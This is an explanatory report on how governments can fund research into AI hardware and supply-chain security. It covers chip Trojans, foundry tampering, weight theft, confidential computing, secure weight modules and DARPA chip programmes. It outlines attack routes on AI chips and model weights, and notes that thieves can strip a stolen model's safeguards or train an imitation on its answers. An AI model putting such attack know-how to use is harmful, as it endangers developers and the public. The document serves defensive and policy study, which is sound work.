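# Government funding mechanisms for AI hardware and supply-chain security research

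## What is to be protected, and how can a government pay for research on it?

Research on AI hardware security aims to make AI chips resistant to attack, prevent tampering before they reach the user, and stop thieves from copying the models that run on them. Governments fund some of this work through programme offices such as the US defence research agency DARPA, through grants and prizes, through flexible American agreements called other transactions, and by buying secure products. The chips, called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU). An accelerator passes through many companies before it is used, and each company is a possible point of attack.

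### From the design to the data centre

A design house writes only part of its own chip. It buys ready-made circuit blocks from outside vendors, and its software assembles the rest from a library of standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits that each perform a simple function. A dishonest supplier could use any of these to add a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, that leaks data or causes faults when something triggers it. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a case in which the designer's own work is clean but the supplier has altered the inside of the library cells, which still perform their normal function. The usual benchmarks for Trojan detection omit this case. Attackers could also target the design software. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) analyses supply-chain attacks on this software, meaning attacks that tamper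 with a part, tool or piece of software before it reaches the user.

The design house then sends the finished layout file to a foundry that makes chips for other companies. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), the foundry, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the file on the way could change the circuit. Functional tests check that a chip does what it should, so they easily miss added functions, and a careful attacker can make the change too small for ordinary optical inspection to detect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that the size and complexity of a modern chip make it harder for an attacker to find the right spot to alter, but also harder for a defender to find the alteration.

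Other firms package the silicon and test it. *CIPHR* (2026) lists counterfeits and overproduction among the risks of outsourcing these steps. A factory can make more chips than its customer ordered and sell the surplus, or a fake can enter the batch. A testing house can also take a chip apart to copy the design, or pass off used chips as new. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) places both threats at this stage. Manufacturing tests don't reliably catch even accidental defects. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, report that many defective chips already pass these tests and later produce wrong results without warning.

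An attacker could swap a part or open and modify a server in transit, so Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to map shipping routes and handling procedures. Servers also contain many parts cheaper than the accelerator. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which leaves them open to supply-chain attack no matter how carefully the accelerator was made.

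Once the machine is installed, firmware becomes a target. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Because it runs beneath the operating system, an attacker who alters it can keep access even after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. Guo and Tomlinson single out the baseboard management controller, a small service processor that lets administrators restart and update a server remotely.

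A running chip can also leak data directly. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data. Weights often cross the link between the server's main processor and the accelerator unencrypted, as *CloakLM* (2026) describes, so someone with physical access could tap the link. Power consumption, timing or radio emissions can also act as side channels, revealing the data because they vary with it.

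Threat models like these describe possible attacks but don't estimate how often they happen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on difficulty in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, for which they asked experts to rate attacks on AI companies' research secrets. The experts considered software supply-chain attacks feasible for almost anyone, but thought hardware attacks much harder for weak attackers, who lack physical access or relationships with manufacturers. Hidden circuits are therefore mainly a concern for those who expect a state to target them.

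### Model weights and the routes to stealing them

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that hold an AI model's abilities. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The standard study of how to protect them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND. It explains that weights are attractive to thieves because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both models have long been superseded. Running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be inferred from them.

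The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so stealing them over a network is easier to notice or block than stealing a password or an idea.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 routes to a model's weights in nine groups. Four groups are conventional intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. A fifth is specific to AI and includes training an imitation on the model's answers. The remaining four are human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate), eavesdropping and side channels, physical entry (including armed break-in), and supply-chain attacks.

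RAND stresses that strength against one group does not make up for weakness against another. This limits what hardware research can achieve. A well-sealed chip would hinder a technician with a probe but would not protect a second copy of the weights on a badly guarded server.

### Five levels of security

RAND grades a defence by the attacker it is meant to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

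| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers making untargeted attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but better access |
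| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's definitions are more cautious at higher security levels. It describes an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations by its attacker. These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker.

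In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, now wants leading AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begins with the requirements that take longest to meet. Hardware is prominent among them, since security features take years to develop and a customer cannot add them to a chip that already exists. (RAND has since renamed its scale WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to make room for a parallel scale for research secrets. The older names remain in general use.)

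### The main hardware defences

Tamper-responsive hardware detects physical interference and reacts, for example by erasing its keys so that the encrypted data it holds can't be read. Tamper-resistant hardware only makes an attack harder, and tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see afterwards that an attack took place. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with an active mesh that senses an intrusion, but much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release heat while still keeping probes out. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip could also keep interrupting the work of a cluster of thousands.

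Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while a processor works on it, so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it. Commercial accelerators now offer it to varying degrees, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the vendors' threat models exclude physical attack, and that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for going further with a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and run the model inside the seal.

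Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a machine is using the approved hardware, firmware and software. A protected component called the root of trust holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record of what the machine has loaded. A remote party can check the signature before, for example, sending the decryption key for the weights. An attacker who extracts the secret key can sign false records, so attestation depends on tamper protection.

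Funders rate the maturity of such inventions by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 (the basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the finished system has been proven in use). A component reaches TRL 4 when it works in the laboratory and TRL 5 when it works in conditions that resemble its real setting. Nevo proposes that publicly funded research on AI hardware should reach at least TRL 5, to narrow the gap between the laboratory and the market. For a tamper-responsive enclosure, that would mean testing it with a hot accelerator under load inside, rather than empty.

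### The legal forms of public money

If a defence department wants that enclosure, American law gives it several ways to pay. They differ in what the department gets and when it pays. Other countries also have contracts, grants and prizes, though the details vary.

A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use. The contract specifies what the department will receive, such as a hundred enclosures or a study of how to build one. Under a fixed-price contract, the department pays mainly on delivery. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it covers the contractor's allowable costs as they arise, even if the enclosure never works. Cost-reimbursement contracts are common in research because its costs are hard to predict. The Department of the Air Force's *Alternate Authorities Guide* (2024) also describes a power to buy the quantities needed for experiments and technical evaluation,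 which suits a buyer who wants to test a few samples by attacking them before ordering more.

A grant supports research that serves a public purpose. The department receives progress reports and perhaps a publication that anyone can read, but no product for its own use. It pays in advance or reimburses costs during the work, and a university that does the research properly doesn't have to repay the money if it fails to find an answer.

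A cooperative agreement has the same purpose and pattern of payment as a grant, but government staff take a substantial part in the work. For instance, they might test each version of the enclosure in a federal laboratory and help decide what the researchers try next.

An other transaction (OT) is an agreement that is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement, and it is exempt from most procurement rules. The government and the developer negotiate the deliverable, which is often a prototype, and the timing of payments, which are often tied to milestones. US defence law has separate provisions for research OTs and prototype OTs.

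In a prize competition, the department announces what the enclosure must do, lets anyone enter, and pays the winner after judging the entries. It receives a demonstration that such an enclosure is possible, but any rights to the design depend on the contest rules. According to the Air Force guide, a prize competition may also lead to a procurement contract or another kind of agreement.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

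Whatever legal form it uses, a government must choose whether to pay for effort or for results. With grants and cost-reimbursement contracts, it pays for effort and commits its money before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. With a prize or a fixed price on delivery, it pays only after the work succeeds. Milestone payments fall in between, because the developer gets part of the money for each completed stage and the government can stop if a stage fails.

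The choice between a grant and a prize determines who bears the risk of failure. A project might cost $2 million and have a one in four chance of producing a working enclosure. With grants, the government spends $2 million on each attempt and an average of $8 million for each success. A company working alone towards a prize would need a reward of at least $8 million to justify the same gamble, since it loses its $2 million three times out of four. At that size, the prize costs the public the same average amount per success as the grants. In practice the prize may have to be larger, because companies dislike risk and rivals reduce each entrant's chance of winning. Entrants must also fund their own work, so a small laboratory without $2 million to spare cannot compete.

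A government that pays for results need not guess in advance which team will succeed or check whether the team is working hard, but it must define success and be able to test for it. That is fairly easy for cooling, because temperature can be measured with a thermometer. It is much harder for security, because an enclosure that has resisted every attack so far may be strong, or may not yet have been tested by a capable attacker.

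## Why should governments pay, and for which research?

AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect their models, so the case for public funding depends on showing that they would otherwise protect them less, or later, than the public needs. Nevo argues in an essay for IFP, an American think tank, that they would, because companies bear only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages a model, and a company spending heavily on security by itself would fall behind its rivals. He adds that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself.

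### Harm that falls on other people

As Nevo points out, a backdoor that a foreign state hides in an AI system and saves for a war would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. Theft hurts the developer more, because the developer loses sales, but much of the harm still falls on others. A thief can remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training and then pass on the altered copy.

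*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations, estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years by investing their own money. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. If these estimates are right, public money for defences against ordinary criminals would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart (2025) describes in *Security* as a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is more hopeful and aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

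These companies can afford the research but may have no reason to pay for it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while some of the hardware projects described below would occupy a small team for a year or two. But if a $10 million project would save a company $6 million in expected losses and save everyone else $50 million, the company would turn it down and the public would be worse off. The government would not have to pay the full amount, because any contribution above $4 million would make the project worthwhile for the company. This is the logic of matched funding, where industry must contribute a stated share.

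The company would fund the project without a subsidy if courts made it pay for the other $50 million of harm. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on why this fails for the largest harms. Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion, so even a judgment for its entire value would cover only 16% of the damage.

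Liability for smaller harms is hard to prove because a victim would have to show that weak security allowed the theft and that the thief's copy caused the damage. Even the US government finds it hard to prove publicly which state carried out a cyberattack, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Liability should work better for harms that victims can trace, such as a leak of customers' data.

### Falling behind rivals

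A leading model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball made this point while objecting to government limits on releases (quoted in Willison, 2026). A security measure that delayed a release would cost the company just as much.

Competition is a better explanation for companies' slow adoption of security measures than for a lack of research. Testing an enclosure in a laboratory doesn't delay any company's product. But if the finished enclosure slows a model down, a company under competitive pressure may not use it, even if the government paid to develop it. A rule that binds every competitor addresses this problem more directly than a grant does. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends baseline security requirements for all AI developers as well as public funding.

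Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 already requires AI software and hardware bought for defence to meet a security framework, according to Eclypsium, which sells tools for complying with such rules. But governments can withdraw a rule before anyone has built the products it requires. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expected American export rules to create demand for secure hardware (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). From 2026, those rules would have required some foreign data centres to have extensive security measures to run the most advanced American models. The US government began to withdraw the rules in May 2025, including their controls on model weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. A firm that had started developing an enclosure for that market would have lost its expected customers.

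Customers create some demand for security even without rules. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know little about a product's risks. Confidential computing is already becoming a selling point, according to *AI Security Priorities*, because attestation lets a company prove to customers that its staff cannot read their data. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into commercial use.

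Private work of this kind reduces a grant's additionality, the part of its outcome that would not have happened without public money. A grant to Microsoft for a product it already plans to sell would mostly save the company money. The same grant would achieve more if it paid for something few customers demand, such as protection against a foreign state with physical access to the server. It could also pay for a shared standard, which a single company has little reason to develop because its rivals would benefit too.

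### Knowledge that governments hold

Secrecy makes it hard to check how far ahead governments are in anti-tamper technology. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists four commercial devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although someone did break an older IBM model, and the makers reveal little about how they work. The paper also mentions rumours of better defences in secret US government projects, but these are a weak basis for funding decisions. Any government lead may also be shrinking. The Defense Science Board's *Executive Summary of the Secure Electronic Processing Task Force*, written for the Pentagon's head of research, notes that secure processors are increasingly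 available commercially.

If the government does have better designs, licensing them to chipmakers would be cheaper than paying a university to reinvent them. Nevo proposes such licensing as part of a wider plan for US agencies, which also includes test facilities where specialists would try to break into AI hardware.

The government's advantage is clearer in testing. No commercial team can fully simulate an attack by one of the most capable states, according to *AI Security Priorities*, while government agencies have offensive tools and intelligence that private testers lack. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* similarly argues that AI companies cannot protect their unreleased models alone. To fill this gap, an agency would have to provide both a grant and its own experts to attack the new hardware.

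### What experts ranked highest

For *AI Security Priorities*, Irregular and RAND consulted more than 20 experts about which work mattered most. They first interviewed five people to help draw up a list of possible projects. Then 14 others rated the importance of each project at a workshop, and seven more scored the effort it would take. The final list had 68 projects, including the following.

| Project | Rank by importance | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
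|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter attacks on AI | 1 | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Public-private partnerships | 6 | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Secure weight module | 8 | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Online hub of security resources | Outside the top ten | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hardware projects did well on importance but badly on cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing came last of the 20 projects whose scores the researchers published. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

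cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project. With nine similar efforts under way, a project scores a tenth of what it would with none. A low score can mean that the work is hard, that many people are doing it, or both. "Effort" also includes the difficulty of coordinating people, so the score does not measure security gained per dollar. It is still a useful warning that a new confidential computing project should do something the existing ones do not.

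The importance ranking is sensitive to individual votes. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so if one of the 14 experts raised a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average score would rise by 6.4 points. The gap between confidential computing in fourth place and the secure weight module in eighth is only 7.2 points. The experts clearly valued hardware security, but their votes are a poor guide to which hardware project should come first.

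Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments, and two of them co-founded and partly own it. They disclose that Irregular could profit from the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that develops monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND told independent reviewers about these conflicts and asked them to look for bias.

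The disclosure does not list confidential computing or the secure weight module among the recommendations that would benefit Irregular, so the conflict of interest casts less doubt on the hardware rankings than on the partnership ranking. However, Sella Nevo of RAND is a senior author of the agenda, wrote the IFP essay, and was the first author of RAND's study of model weights. Because the three works share an author, their agreement on the need for government help is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

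The chapter on public-private partnerships describes options such as secure facilities, joint research and direct subsidies, but does not estimate their costs. It recommends long commitments and notes that earlier partnerships often had contracts of more than 20 years. Contracts that long may suit buildings better than chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an accelerator generation stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched, so a 20-year contract for secure hardware would have to cover at least five generations.

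### Protecting weights while a model runs

A company can encrypt a model's weights in storage, but the computation that runs the model needs full access to both the weights and the user's input, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Confidential computing therefore decrypts them only inside an isolated area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment.

Because chipmakers and cloud companies already sell this technology, much of the remaining work is making it practical. *AI Security Priorities* calls for a common attestation format, because customers must now deal separately with systems from AMD, NVIDIA and others. It also recommends public measurements of how much the protection slows different models, and research on extending it from running models to training them. Public money could add a good deal, since every company would benefit from a common format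 or a reliable benchmark.

Even a well-built system of this kind relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways of tying a model more closely to its hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, so the weights work correctly only on one chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon, which would make them very hard to copy, but replacing the model would mean replacing the chip.

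### The secure weight module

The secure weight module would keep the weights replaceable but remove most of the components that an attacker could exploit. A company would use attestation to check that a sealed device was genuine, then load encrypted weights into it. A user could then send it a question and receive an answer, but the device would have no command for reading out the weights.

The accelerator inside would perform only the operations needed to run a model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to write a copying program. Its memory would have one area for the weights and another for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would let the processor use the weights without moving them into the area that answers leave from. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything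 unexpected.

Banks and other organisations already use sealed devices called hardware security modules to protect cryptographic keys. Those devices contain fairly simple chips, whereas the weight module would need something close to a full GPU. But the weight module's limited set of functions might let engineers prove mathematically that parts of its design were secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors.

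*AI Security Priorities* divides the research into several projects, including designing the restricted accelerator, writing a tamper-resistance standard that accounts for the most capable states, and developing secure ways to manage keys and update firmware. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance at this level would take 18 months to four years to develop. Building the complete module would probably take several years, and the agenda gives no budget for it. One suggested target is to keep the model's slowdown below 10%.

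Even a perfectly sealed device would not stop an attacker from training an imitation on the model's answers. The device could make this harder by revealing less about how likely each word was, adding small random changes to its outputs, or checking for suspicious patterns of questions. Each measure might also make the model less useful to honest customers. Researchers have not yet shown how to limit this leakage reliably, and they could work on the problem without waiting for a secure chip.

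The proposed accelerator would also run only finished models. The weights would need some other protection during training, when the system must keep changing them and passing data between thousands of chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second processor to guard an AI accelerator, while leaving the accelerator able to train models. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the reports on the idea by Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues. The main aim was to help states trust each other's promises about AI. For example, a country could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how the model worked. The hardware could also protect model weights.

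Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the accelerator and the guard, which they call a guarantee processor, inside one enclosure. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which would encrypt outgoing weights so that copies stolen from the network would be unreadable except on approved devices. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking the accelerator unless the owner installed an approved update every three months.

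Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card to avoid waiting for new accelerators. Traffic between servers already passes through this card, and a data centre can replace the card without changing the accelerator. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100 accelerator's capacity. Encrypting everything that moves between the accelerator and its memory would take about 11%, so putting the memory inside the sealed enclosure is much more efficient.

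The enclosure is harder to design, because a single NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest cooling the chip with liquid, or with air forced through metal-coated foam, which would leave a probe no straight path to the chip. Sealing many accelerators together would be quicker to engineer, but nobody could repair a failed one without opening the enclosure, so the operator might have to install spares inside from the start.

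They divide the research into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Develop the guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to assess existing network cards, and 10 to 40 to design a new open-source processor |
| Record what the accelerators compute and check that the record is accurate | About 24 person-years |
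| Check automatically whether the record meets a promise | 4 person-years for simple promises, and 10 or more to explore complex ones |

The four projects would take about 40 to 90 person-years in total, and Petrie and Aarne put the budget for a working version at $10 million to $100 million. These are planning estimates from April 2025. By early 2026, AI was already writing about half of Google's new code, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so the last two projects, which are largely mathematics and software, may now need fewer people. AI will help less with the enclosure, because people still have to build it, heat it and try to break into it.

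Petrie and Aarne think data centres could start using the system within two to four years if they can add the new parts to existing machines. If chipmakers have to build it into their accelerators, the new chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI development. This delay is a reason to fund research before anyone is sure it will be needed. O'Gara and colleagues make the same argument for hardware safeguards in general, and add that governments and companies could later decide not to use them.

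Tamper evidence, the cheapest of the four projects, would do little to stop theft. It deters a state that wants to cheat secretly, but a thief who has already copied the weights may not care about leaving traces. Stopping that thief requires a tamper-responsive enclosure. Petrie and Aarne leave this out of their main plan, partly because they expect companies to develop strong tamper protection anyway to guard their weights. Nevo, however, expects companies to underinvest in security against states. If he is right, tamper-responsive hardware is one of the best uses of public money, but if Petrie and Aarne are right, a grant would mainly pay for work companies already planned to do.

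## How do programme offices such as DARPA work, and what came of their chip security programmes?

A programme office hires a technical expert for a few years, gives that person a budget, and expects them to solve a hard problem or find out why they can't. DARPA is the best-known example. Over the past two decades, DARPA and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, have run at least six programmes to make chips harder to alter, fake or hack. Some produced technology that worked in demonstrations, but there is little public evidence that chipmakers or weapons programmes adopted it.

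### How a programme runs

The programme manager begins with a problem that existing research has left open. In March 2025, for instance, DARPA announced SABER, a programme to find out how well attacks on AI work in battle conditions. SABER concerns drones and military vehicles, so its results will have little bearing on data-centre chips, but its announcement shows how a manager puts a programme together. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), researchers had already fooled many AI systems in the laboratory, but they usually had complete control of the input and often had the model's weights. Nobody knew how well the same attacks would work outdoors, with changing light, bad weather and a moving target.

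DARPA published this problem in a broad agency announcement, an open call that describes what the agency wants to achieve and lets applicants propose their own methods. Because the proposals can differ completely, the agency can fund several approaches at once. Applicants to SABER had 19 days to send a short abstract and just under eight weeks to send a full proposal. DARPA ruled out work that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice. It offered the winners either a procurement contract or an other transaction agreement.

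A manager usually divides the work into technical areas and funds different teams for each. In SABER, several teams develop methods of attack and one team combines them into a toolkit. Research teams that already work for DARPA or other parts of the government supply the drones and vehicles, and a separate government team carries out the attacks. An applicant could bid to develop methods or to build the toolkit, but not both. This division of work also keeps the people who build the tools from grading them. A programme on tamper-responsive enclosures would need the same separation, because a team has little reason to attack its own enclosure as hard as a foreign intelligence service would.

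The manager also decides in advance how to measure progress. SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first month the attackers use only existing tools, to give DARPA a baseline for judging what its own research added. DARPA scores each attack on performance, cost and time. The first exercise measures how much the attackers can slow a driverless ground vehicle, and the second measures how often they can make drones fail their missions. The attackers receive no passwords or model weights beforehand, but they may steal the weights by hacking into the system. If they succeed, DARPA will learn something about protecting models on field equipment, which an enemy may be able to capture.

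Many programmes start with several competing teams and drop the weaker ones between phases. Suppose four teams each receive $2 million to build an enclosure that works on the bench. The best two then receive $4 million each to make it work around a hot accelerator, and the better of those receives $8 million to prepare it for production. The programme costs $24 million, whereas funding all four teams to the end would cost $56 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the early tests are a good guide to later results, and a test on a cold, empty enclosure might eliminate the only design that could have handled the heat.

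Finally, the manager looks for someone to use the result, such as an armed service or a chipmaker. DARPA calls this handover "transition". In SABER, the government team will compile its methods and lessons so that others can test military AI in the same way. A new kind of chip is much harder to hand over, because a manufacturer has to redesign a product around it.

### Six programmes on chip security

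The six chip programmes dealt with different attacks, so success in one would not have made the others unnecessary.

| Programme | Attack it addressed | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST | Changes made to a chip during design or manufacture | A flaw already present in the reference design |
| IRIS | Hidden functions in a chip whose design the buyer cannot trust | A function that the analysis fails to uncover |
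| TIC | Copying or targeted tampering by a foundry | Tampering by someone who holds the complete design |
| SHIELD | Recycled, relabelled or cloned chips | A hidden circuit inside a genuine chip |
| SSITH | Software that exploits weaknesses in a processor | Physical probing of the chip |
| AISS | Side channels, reverse engineering, malicious circuits and supply-chain attacks | An attack on the design software itself |

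### TRUST and IRIS: inspecting the finished chip

When DARPA started its Trusted Integrated Circuits (TRUST) programme, the United States had no comprehensive way to certify that the chips in its weapons were free of malicious circuits. The programme aimed to make these chips trustworthy even if people outside the Pentagon's control had designed and manufactured them.

DARPA's *TRUST* describes the programme's main idea as treating any change to a chip as suspicious. Inspectors look for any difference from the intended design, so they don't have to guess what a clever attacker's Trojan will look like. This method requires a design they trust, and it also picks up harmless differences.

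DARPA therefore measured both the probability that a method detects a change and the probability that it raises a false alarm on a good chip. TRUST had three one-year phases. In each phase, the teams had to examine more transistors in less time, while catching more of the changes and wrongly rejecting fewer good chips.

The false-alarm rate matters because tampering is probably rare. Suppose an attacker has altered one batch of chips in 1,000, and a test catches 90% of altered batches but also rejects 1% of good ones. Among 1,000 batches, the test would raise about 11 alarms, and about ten of them would be false. A buyer who had to throw away ten good batches for each bad one might stop using the test. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, testing 10,000 batches would produce about nine real alarms and one false one.

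To measure detection, someone also has to build Trojans for the teams to find. A "black hat" team at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built test Trojans for TAG, a DARPA project on chip trust, and analysed how well the defenders could find them. A score from such a contest applies only to the kinds of Trojan the attackers thought of. A standard set of tests can leave out a whole class of attack, as the cell-embedded Trojans described earlier show.

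IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits) dealt with chips for which the buyer had no trustworthy design. Researchers had to work out from the chip itself what it did and whether it would last. The USC Information Sciences Institute analysed vulnerabilities and set benchmarks for the programme. It also developed ways to discover the functions of hidden circuit blocks and to detect counterfeit FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. In another DARPA project, Expose, the institute inspected chips in three dimensions with high-resolution X-rays.

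DARPA's public description of TRUST does not include a budget or the detection rates that the teams achieved. There is also no clear public record of a weapons programme adopting the methods of TRUST or IRIS as a routine check. These methods would be harder to apply to an AI accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors. But a data centre may buy thousands of identical accelerators, so a slow inspection that destroys a few samples could still be affordable. It would reveal a change that the foundry had made to the whole batch, though it could miss a single altered chip.

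### TIC: dividing the work between foundries

IARPA's TIC programme set out to develop and demonstrate split manufacturing, in which the foundry receives only part of the design, to prevent tampering. *Trusted Integrated Chips* explains that commercial foundries dominated the production of high-performance chips, and that American researchers and companies needed access to those foundries without giving up control of their designs.

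A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wiring, and a second foundry, which the customer trusts, adds the rest. The first foundry sees millions of components but not all the connections between them, so it can't easily copy the chip or decide where a Trojan would do the most damage. The trusted foundry only has to add wiring to half-finished wafers, so it doesn't need to be able to make the smallest transistors.

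The protection depends on how much the first foundry can guess. Design software tends to place connected components close together to save wire, so their positions reveal some of the missing connections. A designer can move components around to mislead the foundry, but longer wires make the chip slower and use more power. That would be a serious drawback for an AI accelerator, which is sold largely on its speed. The two foundries would also have to align their layers with extreme precision and agree on who pays when a finished chip fails.

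IARPA issued its call for proposals in October 2011 and chose seven lead organisations. Four were universities: Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The others were Northrop Grumman, Raytheon Vision Systems and LGS Innovations. The agency's summary doesn't give the value of the awards or the results, and no clear public record shows that TIC led to a commercial processor being made in this way.

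### SHIELD: an identity for every chip

DARPA created SHIELD to stop counterfeit chips from entering military equipment. DARPA said the programme aimed to make counterfeiting too complicated and slow to be profitable.

Tracking each chip on paper had become impractical. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* gives the example of a Joint Strike Fighter part that changes hands 15 times before final installation. The paper is by Kerry Bernstein, who managed the SHIELD programme at DARPA, and Kane and Lantman, who worked on it at SRI International, a research institute. Their solution was to put a tiny second chip, called a dielet, inside the package of the chip it protects.

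The dielet is 100 micrometres square and 30 micrometres thick, smaller than a grain of fine sand. It has no battery, so it draws power from the radio waves of a wand that a worker holds close to the package. The wand is connected to a phone or tablet. In SRI's version, each dielet contains a secret 256-bit key, and a remote server holds a copy. The server sends a challenge, the dielet uses its key to calculate the answer, and the server checks it. The exchange takes one or two seconds.

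DARPA also wanted to stop counterfeiters from moving a genuine dielet to a fake chip, so the dielet is designed to be so fragile that it should break when someone removes it. Unpowered sensors record attempts to open the package, unsolder the chip or image its interior. AI hardware needs similar tamper evidence on a larger scale, but the dielet gives off almost no heat, so its designers did not have to solve the hardest problem of an accelerator enclosure, which is removing heat.

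In SHIELD's three phases, teams first developed the separate technologies, then designed and manufactured the dielet, and finally had to demonstrate it in an electronics supply chain. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made SRI's dielets, and SRI embedded one in the package of a Xilinx FPGA. By the programme's final stage, the technology had reached TRL 6, which means it had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from a military electronics association, reports that a dielet cost less than one cent, while existing security devices started at 25 cents.

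That price excludes much of the expense of using the dielets. Under SRI's plan, a chipmaker would send its products to a special facility, which would install the dielets and then return the chips or ship them to the customer. Somebody would also have to run the server and give every inspector a reader. And because the server holds copies of the keys, a thief who broke into it could make fake dielets that passed the test.

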